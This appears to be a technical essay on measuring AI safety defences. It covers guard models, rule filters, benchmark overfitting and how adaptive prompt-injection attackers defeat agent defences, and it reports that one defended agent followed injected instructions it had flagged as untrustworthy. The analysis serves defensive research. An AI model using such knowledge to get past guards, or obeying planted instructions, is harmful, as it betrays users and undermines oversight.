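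In the *RvB* experiment, a defence kept what it had learned over four rounds of attacks. The attackers started from harmful requests in a public collection and had up to 30 attempts per request to make a small language model with weak safety training answer. The defence was a guard that used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check prompts against written rules. After each round, GPT-4o-mini looked for patterns in the successful attacks and wrote more general rules, which the defending team added to the existing ones. Each new guard stopped more of the attacks from earlier rounds than the guards before it.

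The good result on old attacks is partly due to the design. The team added rules without replacing any, so a prompt that broke an old rule would normally still break it. Such a rule set would probably block more harmless prompts as it grows. *RvB* reports a false positive rate near zero, but a language model wrote the harmless prompts, and the team had also used them to check new rules before adopting them. The rate for real users' prompts could be higher.

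Retraining a guard model is a harder test of retention, because it can change the model's response to any input. Ming and colleagues followed Sangfor's guard model from the version in use in March 2026 through six updates, each prompted by a threat that had got past it. They scored every version on every threat, mainly with samples of real customer traffic.

| Threat | First version trained on it | F1 score of that version | F1 score of version 6 |
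|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 1 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 2 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 3 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 4 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 5 | 98.44 | 97.87 |

No score on these threats ever fell more than 1.5 points below its first value. To limit such drops, Sangfor trains each version from the base model, rather than from the previous version, on everything kept from earlier rounds. A new version can go live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Versions that narrowly fail get a further stage of training. In the fifth round, this stage raised the score on classical Chinese from 93.76 to 96.41.

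The 5-point rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses can add up. A guard could lose 5 points on the same threat in each of five successive updates, 25 in all, and pass every time. Nothing like that happened here, but comparing each score with the best earlier one would prevent it.

The updates also reduced false alarms on the new threats. Before the updates, the guard wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless role-play requests, while the version trained on role-play flagged 1.7%. For gambling, the rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. Sangfor's training data pairs harmful examples with harmless ones in the same style or on the same subject, which probably explains much of the drop.

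The repair assumption mostly held as well. Sangfor's automated process dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that came up between April and June. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

The guard's scores on general safety benchmarks mostly held steady, with a few dips. On OpenAIM, for example, it scored 77.0 before the updates, 73.8 at version 4 and 76.8 at version 6. Anyone who compared only the first and last versions would have missed the drop at version 4. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in code written by successive generations of language models. When each model had 50 attempts at a task, the gap between working code and secure code widened in the middle generation and narrowed in the newest for three developers. A study with only two versions per developer would have found steady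 improvement.

A total score can also hide changes between two neighbouring versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share of cases whose outcome differs from one version to the next:

D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is what version t does with case x, such as blocking it or letting it through. In the email example, coverage rose by two cases out of 20, but four outcomes changed (the three forwarding emails and the auditors' invoice), so D was 20%. The developer can use D to see how many cases to look at. A high value is not bad in itself, but one of these four changes was a new error.

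### Repairs that do damage elsewhere

A defence that blocked everything would satisfy all three assumptions of Majumdar and Chavan's theorem. To check retention in practice, they therefore propose keeping two growing lists, one of attacks that every new version must block and one of harmless inputs that it must let through.

A second experiment in *RvB* shows why it matters to test harmless use as well as attacks. An automated repair agent had to fix ten known vulnerabilities in a pharmacy's web application. A repair that breaks the application also stops the attack, so *RvB* counted a repair as successful only if the attack failed and the service still worked. When the agent received precise reports from an attacking agent, its success rate reached 90% after five rounds, and it did not disrupt the service. Agents that worked together without such reports broke the service in up to 60% of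 cases. The difference is large, although the percentages are rough because there were only ten vulnerabilities.

New defences can have weaknesses of their own. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) found security flaws in guard tools that an AI agent had written. The agent often left such flaws in even when told to avoid them, apparently because it focused on whether the tool could detect attacks.

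Fixing a false alarm can also open a gap. Suppose the developer of the email filter fixes the false alarm on the auditors' invoice by exempting emails from the finance office. Coverage rises again, from 90% to 95%. But the filter will now let through a malicious email that appears to come from the finance office, and the benchmark contains no such email.

Conventional security has a long public record of such exceptions. Sigma is a shared collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack, and many organisations use them. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rules in Sigma and in a similar collection from the company Splunk. Maintainers had changed what about 56% of the rules detect, and over half of these changed rules had both gained and lost conditions. Between a quarter and a third alternated between catching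 more and raising fewer false alarms. Exact reversals affected 9.2% of the revised Sigma rules and 25.4% of the revised Splunk rules, although many of these reversals only switched between two ways of writing the same condition.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined 8,234 revisions made to Sigma rules over nine years. They found 1,642 that added exceptions without widening what the rule searches for and 304 that withdrew exceptions, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years.

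Exceptions were usually added for a good reason. One rule detects programs that load a Windows component often used by backup software, and also by ransomware just before it encrypts files. Of the 27 exceptions its maintainers added over the years, 24 remain and the other three were only respelled. One of the remaining exceptions covers the entire folder where Windows keeps most installed programs. Users are asked in a comment in the rule to replace this exception with the specific programs they run, and it has not changed in three and a half years.

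Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because people reconsider a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception stops those alerts. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the timing of withdrawals. Of the exceptions that maintainers withdrew, they withdrew about three quarters within a year and hardly any after two. Maintainers were no quicker to withdraw an exception when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique, but there were only 71 such exceptions, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

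The counts depend on an automatic test for narrowing. One author checked a sample by hand and found that 48 of the 58 detected narrowings that could be judged were correct. Such errors probably affect the ratio of 5.4 to 1 less than the counts, because they affect both sides of the ratio. A bigger limitation is that the study covers a public collection rather than any organisation's live system, where staff may remove exceptions or add many more. The study also measures what the rules stopped matching, but doesn't show that any attacker took advantage.

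Rule filters for AI agents can collect exceptions in the same way. The equivalent for a guard model would be retraining it on harmless inputs that it wrongly flagged, and the resulting exceptions would be harder to inspect because there is no written list of them. In either case, a benchmark will reveal the new gap only if it includes an attack that fits the exception. Whoever adds the exception to the email filter would therefore also need to add a malicious email that appears to come from the finance office to the benchmark at the same time.

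## Overfitting: its forms, its statistics and the evidence on unseen cases

The third premise behind reading a higher score as better protection is that repairs also work on unseen cases of the same kind. A repair can last for years and do no damage elsewhere, but still work only on the cases that prompted it. Whether it works on unseen cases depends on which features of the original cases it relies on, and on how much the developer learned about the benchmark while making the repair.

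### A definition that compares gains

Let C_B be a defence's coverage of the benchmark, and C_N its coverage of new cases of the kind the benchmark represents. Then

overfitting = [C_B(after) − C_B(before)] − [C_N(after) − C_N(before)]

In the email assistant example, the rule about outside addresses raised coverage of the ten harmful emails from 60% to 90%. Suppose the company then collects new malicious emails, and the rule raises coverage of those from 50% to 70%. The gain was 30 percentage points on the original emails and 20 on the new ones, so overfitting is 10 points. The rule was still worth adding, because it also improved coverage of the new emails.

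The filter in this example already did worse on the new emails before the repair, at 50% against 60%. That difference is not overfitting, and the new emails may just be harder. The formula compares gains, which removes a constant difference in difficulty.

A rule written to catch one missed email isn't overfitted merely because it was written to pass a test. If it catches similar emails as reliably as the original, the gain on new emails of that kind is just as large, and there is no overfitting on that kind. Overfitting can still arise from the mix of emails in the benchmark. Requests to forward documents make up three of the ten harmful emails in the benchmark. If they make up one in 20 of the malicious emails the company receives, even a perfect rule gains only 5 points there, compared with 30 on the benchmark. The 25 points of overfitting come from the benchmark's proportions rather than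 from a fault in the rule.

Overfitting is harder to detect when a public benchmark has entered a guard model's training data unnoticed. If the new version trained on the benchmark and the old one didn't, the benchmark score will probably rise by more than coverage of new cases, which is overfitting even if unintended. But if both versions trained on it, the formula can fail to detect the problem. A model that already scores 97% from memory can gain only three more points on the benchmark, however much it improves on new cases. The difference between C_B and C_N is therefore worth checking for a single version too, as long as the new cases are about equally hard.

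### What a repair can fit

Repairs can overfit in several ways, and different checks reveal them.

| What the repair fits | Email example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The items | The filter blocks the exact text of the three forwarding emails | Any other forwarding email |
| Their surface conventions | The filter flags a stock phrase that the benchmark's author used in all three | Forwarding emails by a different author |
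| The rubric's categories | The filter covers theft of documents, the only kind of theft in the rubric | Emails that ask for the user's contact list |
| The scorer | The filter flags the email, which earns the point, but the assistant sends the document anyway | Checking whether the document left the company |

Testing on held-back cases from the same benchmark reveals only the first of these problems. The held-back emails would have the same author, categories and scorer, so a filter that relies on the author's stock phrase would still pass.

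AI agents that write down their own lessons often fit them to the items they learned from. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) had three coding agents fix security flaws in their own code, then write notes on what they had learned. In later sessions, the notes cut how often the agents repeated the flaw in a variant of the same programming problem from 36.7% to about 14%. On different problems with the same type of flaw, the rate fell from 18.3% to 13.9%, which could be chance. Of the 28 notes, 13 tied the lesson to functions or fields that existed only in the original task.

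The guard models mentioned earlier that refuse harmless text because of a single word typical of attacks have fitted a surface convention. Fitting to categories is harder to demonstrate, but figures in *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with it. The paper tested 19 guard models on cases built from more than 150 published safety policies, and observed that organisations usually draw up their lists of risks independently. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, the F1 score on cases from messaging platforms rose from 49.7 to 62.1, while the score on cases about European data protection law fell from 64.4 to 6.0. A developer with a benchmark of social media harms would have seen only the improvement. The figures don't show why the other score fell.

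To avoid fitting to the scorer, Guo and colleagues, like *RvB*, count code as a success only if it is secure and still works.

### The chance error of a score

Even a defence that nobody has tuned will score a little higher or lower on a benchmark than on new cases, because the benchmark is a sample. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result, Hoeffding's bound. If a benchmark has n cases drawn independently from the population of interest, the probability that one fixed defence's score is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k defences, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is no more than k times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

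ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

For 300 cases and a 5% risk (δ = 0.05), the margin is 7.8 percentage points for one defence. It grows slowly with the number of versions, to 11.8 points for 100 versions and 14.7 for 10,000. For the 20 cases in the email example, the margin is 30 points even for a single version, so a rise from 80% to 90% is very weak evidence of improvement on new emails.

The bound is conservative because it has to hold for any level of coverage. For a defence whose true coverage is 95%, the usual 95% margin on 300 cases is about 2.5 points. But the bound holds only if the cases are independent, and attack benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. If 300 cases came from 30 templates and a defence treated all ten versions of each template alike, the benchmark would be only as informative as 30 independent cases, and the bound's margin for one defence would be about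 25 points.

### When each version depends on earlier scores

The figure of 11.8 points for 100 versions holds only if the developer chose all of them before seeing any scores. In a development loop, the developer bases each new version partly on how the last one scored, so the new version is not independent of the benchmark.

As an extreme example, suppose a developer makes 100 filters that each sort emails arbitrarily into harmful and harmless, so each classifies about 50% of new emails correctly. On 300 benchmark emails, luck typically moves a filter's score two or three points above or below 50%. The developer reverses the verdicts of every filter that scored below 50%, so that all of them now score slightly above it, and builds a final filter that follows the majority vote of the 100. This final filter will score about 68% on the benchmark but still classify only about 50% of new emails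 correctly. The error is 18 points, well over 11.8, even though the developer saw only the scores.

Nobody develops a defence like this, but the example shows that scores alone can reveal enough about a benchmark to make it misleading. Blum and Hardt report that the error of an ordinary public leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), the number of questions an analyst can answer accurately from a sample can grow exponentially with the sample's size if the questions are fixed in advance. It can grow only linearly if each question depends on earlier answers and the analyst gets exact averages.

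*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a remedy that limits what the developer learns about the test cases. The developer works freely on one set of cases and can consult a second set, the reusable holdout, only through a program. For each new version, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it only confirms that; otherwise, it reports a figure with random noise added. A developer who isn't overfitting therefore learns almost nothing about the second set and can keep using it for a very long time. The second set loses some of its usefulness each time the two scores diverge.

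Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants submit many versions and want to know how they are doing.

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. When a new version beats the entrant's best published score by more than one step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

This would defeat the developer of the worthless filters, who needs to know whether each one scored slightly above or slightly below 50%. In general, the published score can improve only a limited number of times before it reaches 100%, which limits how much the entrant can learn. The proven upper limit on the Ladder's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

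But the guarantee is weak for small benchmarks. With 300 cases and 100 versions, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 50 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of step. With 10,000 cases, it allows about 15 points. These are worst-case figures, and on submissions from a real competition the Ladder's ranking was close to the ordinary one. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. An entrant with several accounts can also get more information, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams in a company that share a benchmark and compare notes would have the same effect.

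*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) goes further and reveals only whether a version passes. Suppose the developer submits versions until one passes, then stops. Every answer before the last is "fail", so the developer could in principle have produced the same sequence of versions in advance by assuming that each one would fail. The margin for 100 versions is therefore 11.8 points again, as if they had all been fixed in advance. The drawback is that the developer doesn't learn how close each version came to passing.

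### Reading the failed cases

All these methods assume the developer sees at most a score. In the development loop, the developer also reads the failed cases, which reveals far more.

An argument in the reusable holdout paper shows how much more. If everything the developer has learned about the benchmark fits into b bits, it can have led to at most 2ᵇ versions of the defence. Hoeffding's bound can cover all of them at once if 2ᵇ replaces k. For 300 cases at 95% confidence, this gives the following margins.

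| What the developer has learned | Approximate bits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7.8 points |
| Whether each of ten versions passed | 10 | 13.3 points |
| The exact scores of ten versions | 82 | 32 points |
| The text of one email of 110 characters | 880 | Over 100 points |

A margin of more than 100 points guarantees nothing, since a score can't be off by more than 100 points. Reading one short email is enough to produce a margin that large.

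After reading the email, the developer may have written an excellent general rule that doesn't overfit. But the repaired filter's success on that email can no longer confirm this, because the email has become training data. It shows only that the developer could write a rule for an email they had read.

Besides testing the agents' own notes, Guo and colleagues built a system that reads an agent's security failures and gradually revises a library of written principles for the agent to follow. On the tasks used for the revisions, the share of attempts that produced secure, working code rose from 55–58% to 74–81% across the three agents. On validation tasks, which the system used only to choose between finished libraries, it rose from 39–43% to 54–58%. The gain was about 20 points on the revision tasks and about 15 on the validation tasks, so there was some overfitting, but most of the improvement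 carried over.

### Evidence from image recognition and Kaggle

The theory describes what can go wrong in the worst case. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked how much overfitting had occurred in image recognition, where researchers had reused the same test sets for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by taking images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. They then tested a wide range of published models on the new sets.

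They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the model's error rate, D is the population the old images came from, and D′ is the population the new ones came from. The first part is the adaptivity gap, which results from fitting models to the old images. The second is any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one percentage point either way.

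Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. That looks like overfitting, but the pattern across models suggests otherwise. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, since they came after more years of tuning. In fact they lost less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly

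new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

so a model that gained 10 points on the old images gained about 11 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The ranking of the models also barely changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost reproduce the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest of the images they had collected. By the definition used here, the overfitting was zero or slightly negative.

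The result is a little less favourable if one counts errors, which matter more for a defence. Of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues highlight, the weakest made nine times as many errors as the best on the old images (14.4% against 1.6%) and six times as many on the new ones (26.9% against 4.5%). Harder images could also explain the smaller ratio on the new set.

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides another test of overfitting. During a competition, entrants see a public score based on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on another part. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that comparing scores on the two parts frequently revealed significant overfitting. Later studies found less. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a 2019 analysis of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of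 large-scale overfitting, and attributed poor results on new data more to differences between the data sets than to overfitting. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) found no substantial overfitting in six competitions, and suggests that entrants may have noticed from a falling public score that they were starting to overfit their own validation data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and final scores generally move together, although they can vary considerably.

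*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception, a physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants in which the team leading the public ranking finished eighth. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

These results are good evidence that repeated testing does less harm in practice than the theory allows, but they may not apply to benchmarks of attacks. Developers of defences often base their repairs directly on the failed cases, whereas ImageNet researchers use the benchmark mainly to choose between models trained on a large separate set, and Kaggle entrants see only scores. Benchmarks of attacks are also much smaller, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites work that frequently found drops between validation and test scores, especially with about 1,000 cases or fewer. Attackers also try to fool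 the defence, while the people who supplied ImageNet's photographs were not trying to fool the models.

### Guard models on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. All nine models for which Young lists both figures did worse on the new prompts.

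Part of the explanation is the mix of prompts. The public set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set had 135 harmful and only ten harmless. A guard that let everything through would have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 31 points without any overfitting.

This can be corrected for approximately. Young reports how many harmful prompts each model caught in total and how many of the new prompts it judged correctly. The only unknown is how many of those correct judgements were about the ten harmless prompts, so the corrected figure for each model falls within a narrow range.

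| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

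(Young's list of sources includes 100 harmless prompts that are missing from the totals. The ranges use the totals, which reproduce the published accuracies.)

The mix of prompts explains almost all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy. The model caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public collections and a similar share of the new ones. Accounting for the mix reduces ShieldGemma-9B's drop from 28 points to at most nine. But the mix explains almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, which caught nine in ten harmful prompts in the public collections and about one in three of the new ones.

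The new prompts were probably harder as well. Young explains that many public prompts state a harmful purpose openly, while the new ones hide it behind a professional pretext, such as a supplier asking how to get into a company's database. The models together misjudged 96.8% of the prompts with a business pretext, but at most 27.8% in any category of JailbreakBench, one of the public collections. Some of the new prompts may not be harmful, such as Young's example asking what security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

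Qwen3Guard-8B caught more harmful prompts than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B in the public collections but fewer among the new prompts, although the two are about equally lenient with harmless prompts. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this reversal, since harder images in Recht and colleagues' experiment lowered every model's score but left the order almost intact. One would expect the reversal if Qwen3Guard-8B had fitted the public prompts, or the style in which people write them, more closely. The evidence is suggestive at best because it rests on 135 harmful prompts from one author, and Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove that public prompts had entered the training data.

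A better test would follow Recht and colleagues' method by having people write new prompts using the same procedure as for the public ones. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that 91.0% is a poor predictor of how Qwen3Guard-8B handles disguised requests, whatever the cause.

### Rules for finding flaws in an AI agent

Security rules written from known failures can work well on later ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and can control its files, browser and accounts. They used 446 published security advisories, each describing a flaw in OpenClaw's code that its developers had since fixed. From the 229 advisories published before April 2026, they wrote a set of rules, called ClawAudit, for Semgrep and CodeQL, two existing tools that search source code for signs of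 such flaws. They collected the 217 later advisories only after finishing the rules, and tested the rules on them once.

| Tool | Earlier advisories, without and with the new rules | Later advisories, without and with the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 25.3% → 65.5% | 21.7% → 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 12.2% → 79.0% | 13.8% → 75.1% |

For CodeQL, the rules raised the share of advisories detected by 66.8 percentage points on the advisories they came from and by 61.3 points on later ones, so overfitting was 5.5 points. For Semgrep it was −4.9 points, meaning the rules added more on the later advisories. With about 220 advisories in each group, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The similar gains on both groups are strong evidence that the rules do more than match the earlier flaws.

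The small loss for CodeQL came mostly from one type of flaw, which lets an attacker make the program run their commands. Two of the rules looked for a pattern of code too narrow to cover the later flaws, because they had fitted a surface convention of the earlier cases.

A bigger doubt is whether the scorer counted only real detections. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if a tool raised an alert anywhere in a file that the developers had changed to fix it, so some of those alerts may have been about something else. When the researchers ran the rules on a current version of OpenClaw, each tool produced over 3,400 alerts, and only six of the 50 they inspected were correct. The rules weren't flagging everything, since CodeQL's 3,756 alerts can have touched at most 23% of the 16,433 files. But alerts probably cluster in the same security-related files that developers later have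 to fix, so the true detection rate could be well below 75%. A held-out set doesn't solve this problem, because the scorer used the same loose criterion for both groups of advisories.

All the advisories also came from one program. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on similar agents but did not test this.

### How far learned principles carry

Guo and colleagues compared advice tied more or less closely to the original failures. Their agents read a library of principles before writing code, and the library began as 218 published principles for human programmers. Without guidance, the agents introduced the flaw under study in 27.5% of attempts. The full set of principles lowered the rate only to 24.2%, while a principle restated for the relevant class of code lowered it to 16.7% and advice written for the individual task lowered it to 6.9%. Advice for one task is of no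 use for the next, so the system aims for principles restated for a class of code. It also sends back any revision that mentions names or details from a training task.

On new families of Python problems, the approach raised the share of the agents' working code that was also secure from 79.7–81.9% to 97.1–98.5%, with no loss of working code. Each family of similar problems was either entirely in the training set or entirely out of it, so the agents could not have succeeded just by recognising a variant of a training problem.

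Transfer to other programming languages was much poorer. Guo and colleagues gave one agent the library learned from Python and tested the agent on a second benchmark with five languages. In Python, the share of working code that was secure rose from 70.2% to 88.6%, and slightly more of the code worked. In C, C++ and JavaScript, the agent wrote less working code than without the library. In JavaScript, the share of attempts that worked fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. Both security and working code seem to have improved in Go, but there were only seven Go tasks. Guo and colleagues conclude that learning transfers within the language it came from.

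Within Python, the principles stopped helping when the tasks changed from single functions to features in large existing projects. Only 13.5% of the agent's working code for these features was secure without guidance, and 13.0% was secure with a library of principles learned from such projects. Avoiding about half of the failures Guo and colleagues examined required knowing how the particular project handled security. Of the security problems the system identified in these projects, 98% concerned only one task, compared with 70% for single functions, so the problems seldom had a shared cause that a principle could address.

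## Attackers who respond to the defence

The last premise is that attackers will keep doing what they did before the repair. Suppose the developer of the email filter has a perfect sample of the malicious emails the company receives this month, and the filter catches 98% of them. That figure is accurate for this month, but next month's emails may be different, because attackers can find out which emails get through and send more of those.

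### The average and the worst case

Suppose a defence always blocks 98 of 100 types of attack and never blocks the other two. In a static test with the same number of cases of each type, 2% of attacks succeed. An attacker who doesn't know which two types work can try the types in random order until one succeeds, which takes about 34 attempts on average. The attacker can then use only that type and succeed every time.

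Let pᵢ be the share of attacks that belong to type i, and sᵢ the probability that an attack of that type succeeds. A static test estimates the average

Σ pᵢsᵢ

with shares that were fixed in advance. An attacker who has learned the values of sᵢ chooses the shares, and puts everything on the type that works best. The success rate is then

max sᵢ

In the example, the average is 2% and the maximum is 100%. A larger or more representative sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, but the average is still the wrong figure for this attacker.

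The development loop changes the two figures very differently.

| Types still open, of 100 | Static attack success rate | Average attempts to find an open type | Chance of finding one within ten attempts | Success rate once found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 34 | 19% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 51 | 10% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | none to find | 0% | 0% |

A developer who closes eight of ten open types cuts the static rate from 10% to 2% and makes the attacker's search almost four times as long. These repairs help if the attacker gives up early, but an attacker who keeps searching will eventually succeed unless the developer closes all ten.

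Most attackers probably don't search this systematically. If one in ten does, and the rest keep using the attack types in the original proportions, the overall success rate is 11.8%, nearly six times the benchmark figure. The share of attackers using an open type could grow quickly, since one person who finds one can tell others about it or sell it to them.

### Fixed and adapting attackers compared

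*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between static and adaptive attacks for seven existing defences. The tests used AgentDojo, the benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to a planted instruction meant to divert it. The static test ran five fixed attacks on 420 cases. The adaptive test ran six automated attackers, four of which could make between 80 and 260 attempts per case. Because running these attackers is expensive, the adaptive test had only 40 cases.

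The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack in each test. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Defence | How it works | Highest static rate | Highest adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as coming from outside | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders around retrieved text | 25.5% | 27.5% |
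| PromptGuard | Filters retrieved text with a guard model | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Filters retrieved text with a guard model | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | Checks retrieved text for side effects in a hidden test | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with a hidden second run | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the agent's model to ignore planted instructions | 4.5% | 25.0% |

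The average over the seven defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent's model, the rise was 11.5 percentage points.

Adaptation does not account for all of this rise, because the two tests used different cases. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because a simple fixed attack had already worked in each one against the undefended agent. The rate for the undefended agent rose too, by 11 points.

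Comparing each defence with the undefended agent in the same test removes part of the problem. By this measure, PIGuard cut the highest attack success rate by 88% in the static test and by 13% in the adaptive one. MetaSecAlign's reduction fell from 90% to 57%. Sandwiching's rose from 45% to 52%, so there is no sign that the attackers learned to get around it specifically. With 40 cases, the usual margin of error on a rate of 50% is about 15 points either way, so only large changes, such as PIGuard's, mean much.

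A developer who chose among the seven defences by their results against the five fixed attacks would have picked PIGuard, which had the lowest average attack success rate, at 3.3%. Against the six adapting attackers, its average was 33.8%, slightly higher than the 32.1% with no defence at all.

The adaptive figures are probably too low as estimates of the worst case. The best of the six attackers succeeded in only 23 of the 40 cases against the undefended agent, even though a simple attack was known to work in every case. Adaptive results depend heavily on who does the attacking, and more capable attackers can do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on the static version of AgentDojo and 96% of the time when the attacks adapted. In the study by He and colleagues, which used other models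 and search methods, attackers never got above 25% against the same defence.

### Why low static rates did not last

He and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the defences judge whether text resembles an injection, when they should judge whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. An attacker can keep rewriting the text until it no longer looks suspicious, but cannot change what the user asked for.

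An experiment by He and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained the agent's model on examples of attacks, with and without teaching it to reason about whether each action followed from the user's request. The reasoning lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks left out of training from 19.6% to 4.2%. The success rate of one of the adapting attackers fell from 40.0% to 27.5%, a difference of five cases in 40.

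Their other explanation is that the training examples lack variety. An automated attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one approach that works and repeat it, so the defence trains on thousands of versions of the same attack. In the experiment without reasoning, the training examples included successful attacks by such an attacker. The average success rate of the five fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of them rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The generated examples mostly resembled two of the other four, which may explain part of the fall in the average.

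A model trained on more attacks can even be easier to attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two published attack tools, run at the universities where He and colleagues work. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three new attacks on 40 cases. The new attacks succeeded in up to 19 cases against the version trained on the larger collection, and in up to 11 against the other version.

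A gap of eight cases could be due to chance, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it at least partly to repetition because, by their measure, early on both collections stopped adding much that was new. A developer's count of the attacks that the loop has found and repaired may therefore consist mostly of rewordings of earlier attacks.

### A defence that checks the user's task

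He and colleagues built a defence, called RETA, to address both problems. It involves two stages of training.

1. An attacking model generates injections against the undefended agent. It gets a reward for succeeding and an extra reward for using an approach that its earlier successes don't explain. Every successful injection goes into a collection.
2. The agent's model trains on that collection. It gets separate rewards for not carrying out the planted instruction, for finishing the user's task, and for reasoning about whether each action follows from what the user asked.

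RETA did much better than the other defences under adaptive attack. The attackers' average success rate was 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and the most successful attacker reached 7.5% and 5.0% respectively. Tests of the separate parts suggest that both mattered. Against the attacker that was most successful overall, a version trained only on fixed attacks failed in 20 of 40 cases, a version trained on the varied collection in seven, and the full system in three.

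Three failures in 40 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 20% on cases like these. A real attacker could also use more than one method. The six attackers succeeded seven times in total on Qwen3-4B, so the defence failed against at least one of them in between three and seven of the 40 cases (7.5% to 17.5%). He and colleagues chose the attackers and their budgets, and nobody yet knows how RETA would do against testers who set out to break it.

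With the defence, the agent running on Qwen3-4B took two to three times as long per task. Under adaptive attack, it finished 55.8% of users' tasks, about the same as the undefended agent (57.5%) but fewer than the agent with MetaSecAlign (69.2%). It sometimes refused to use retrieved information that the task required. At other times, it identified an instruction as untrustworthy in its written reasoning but followed it anyway.

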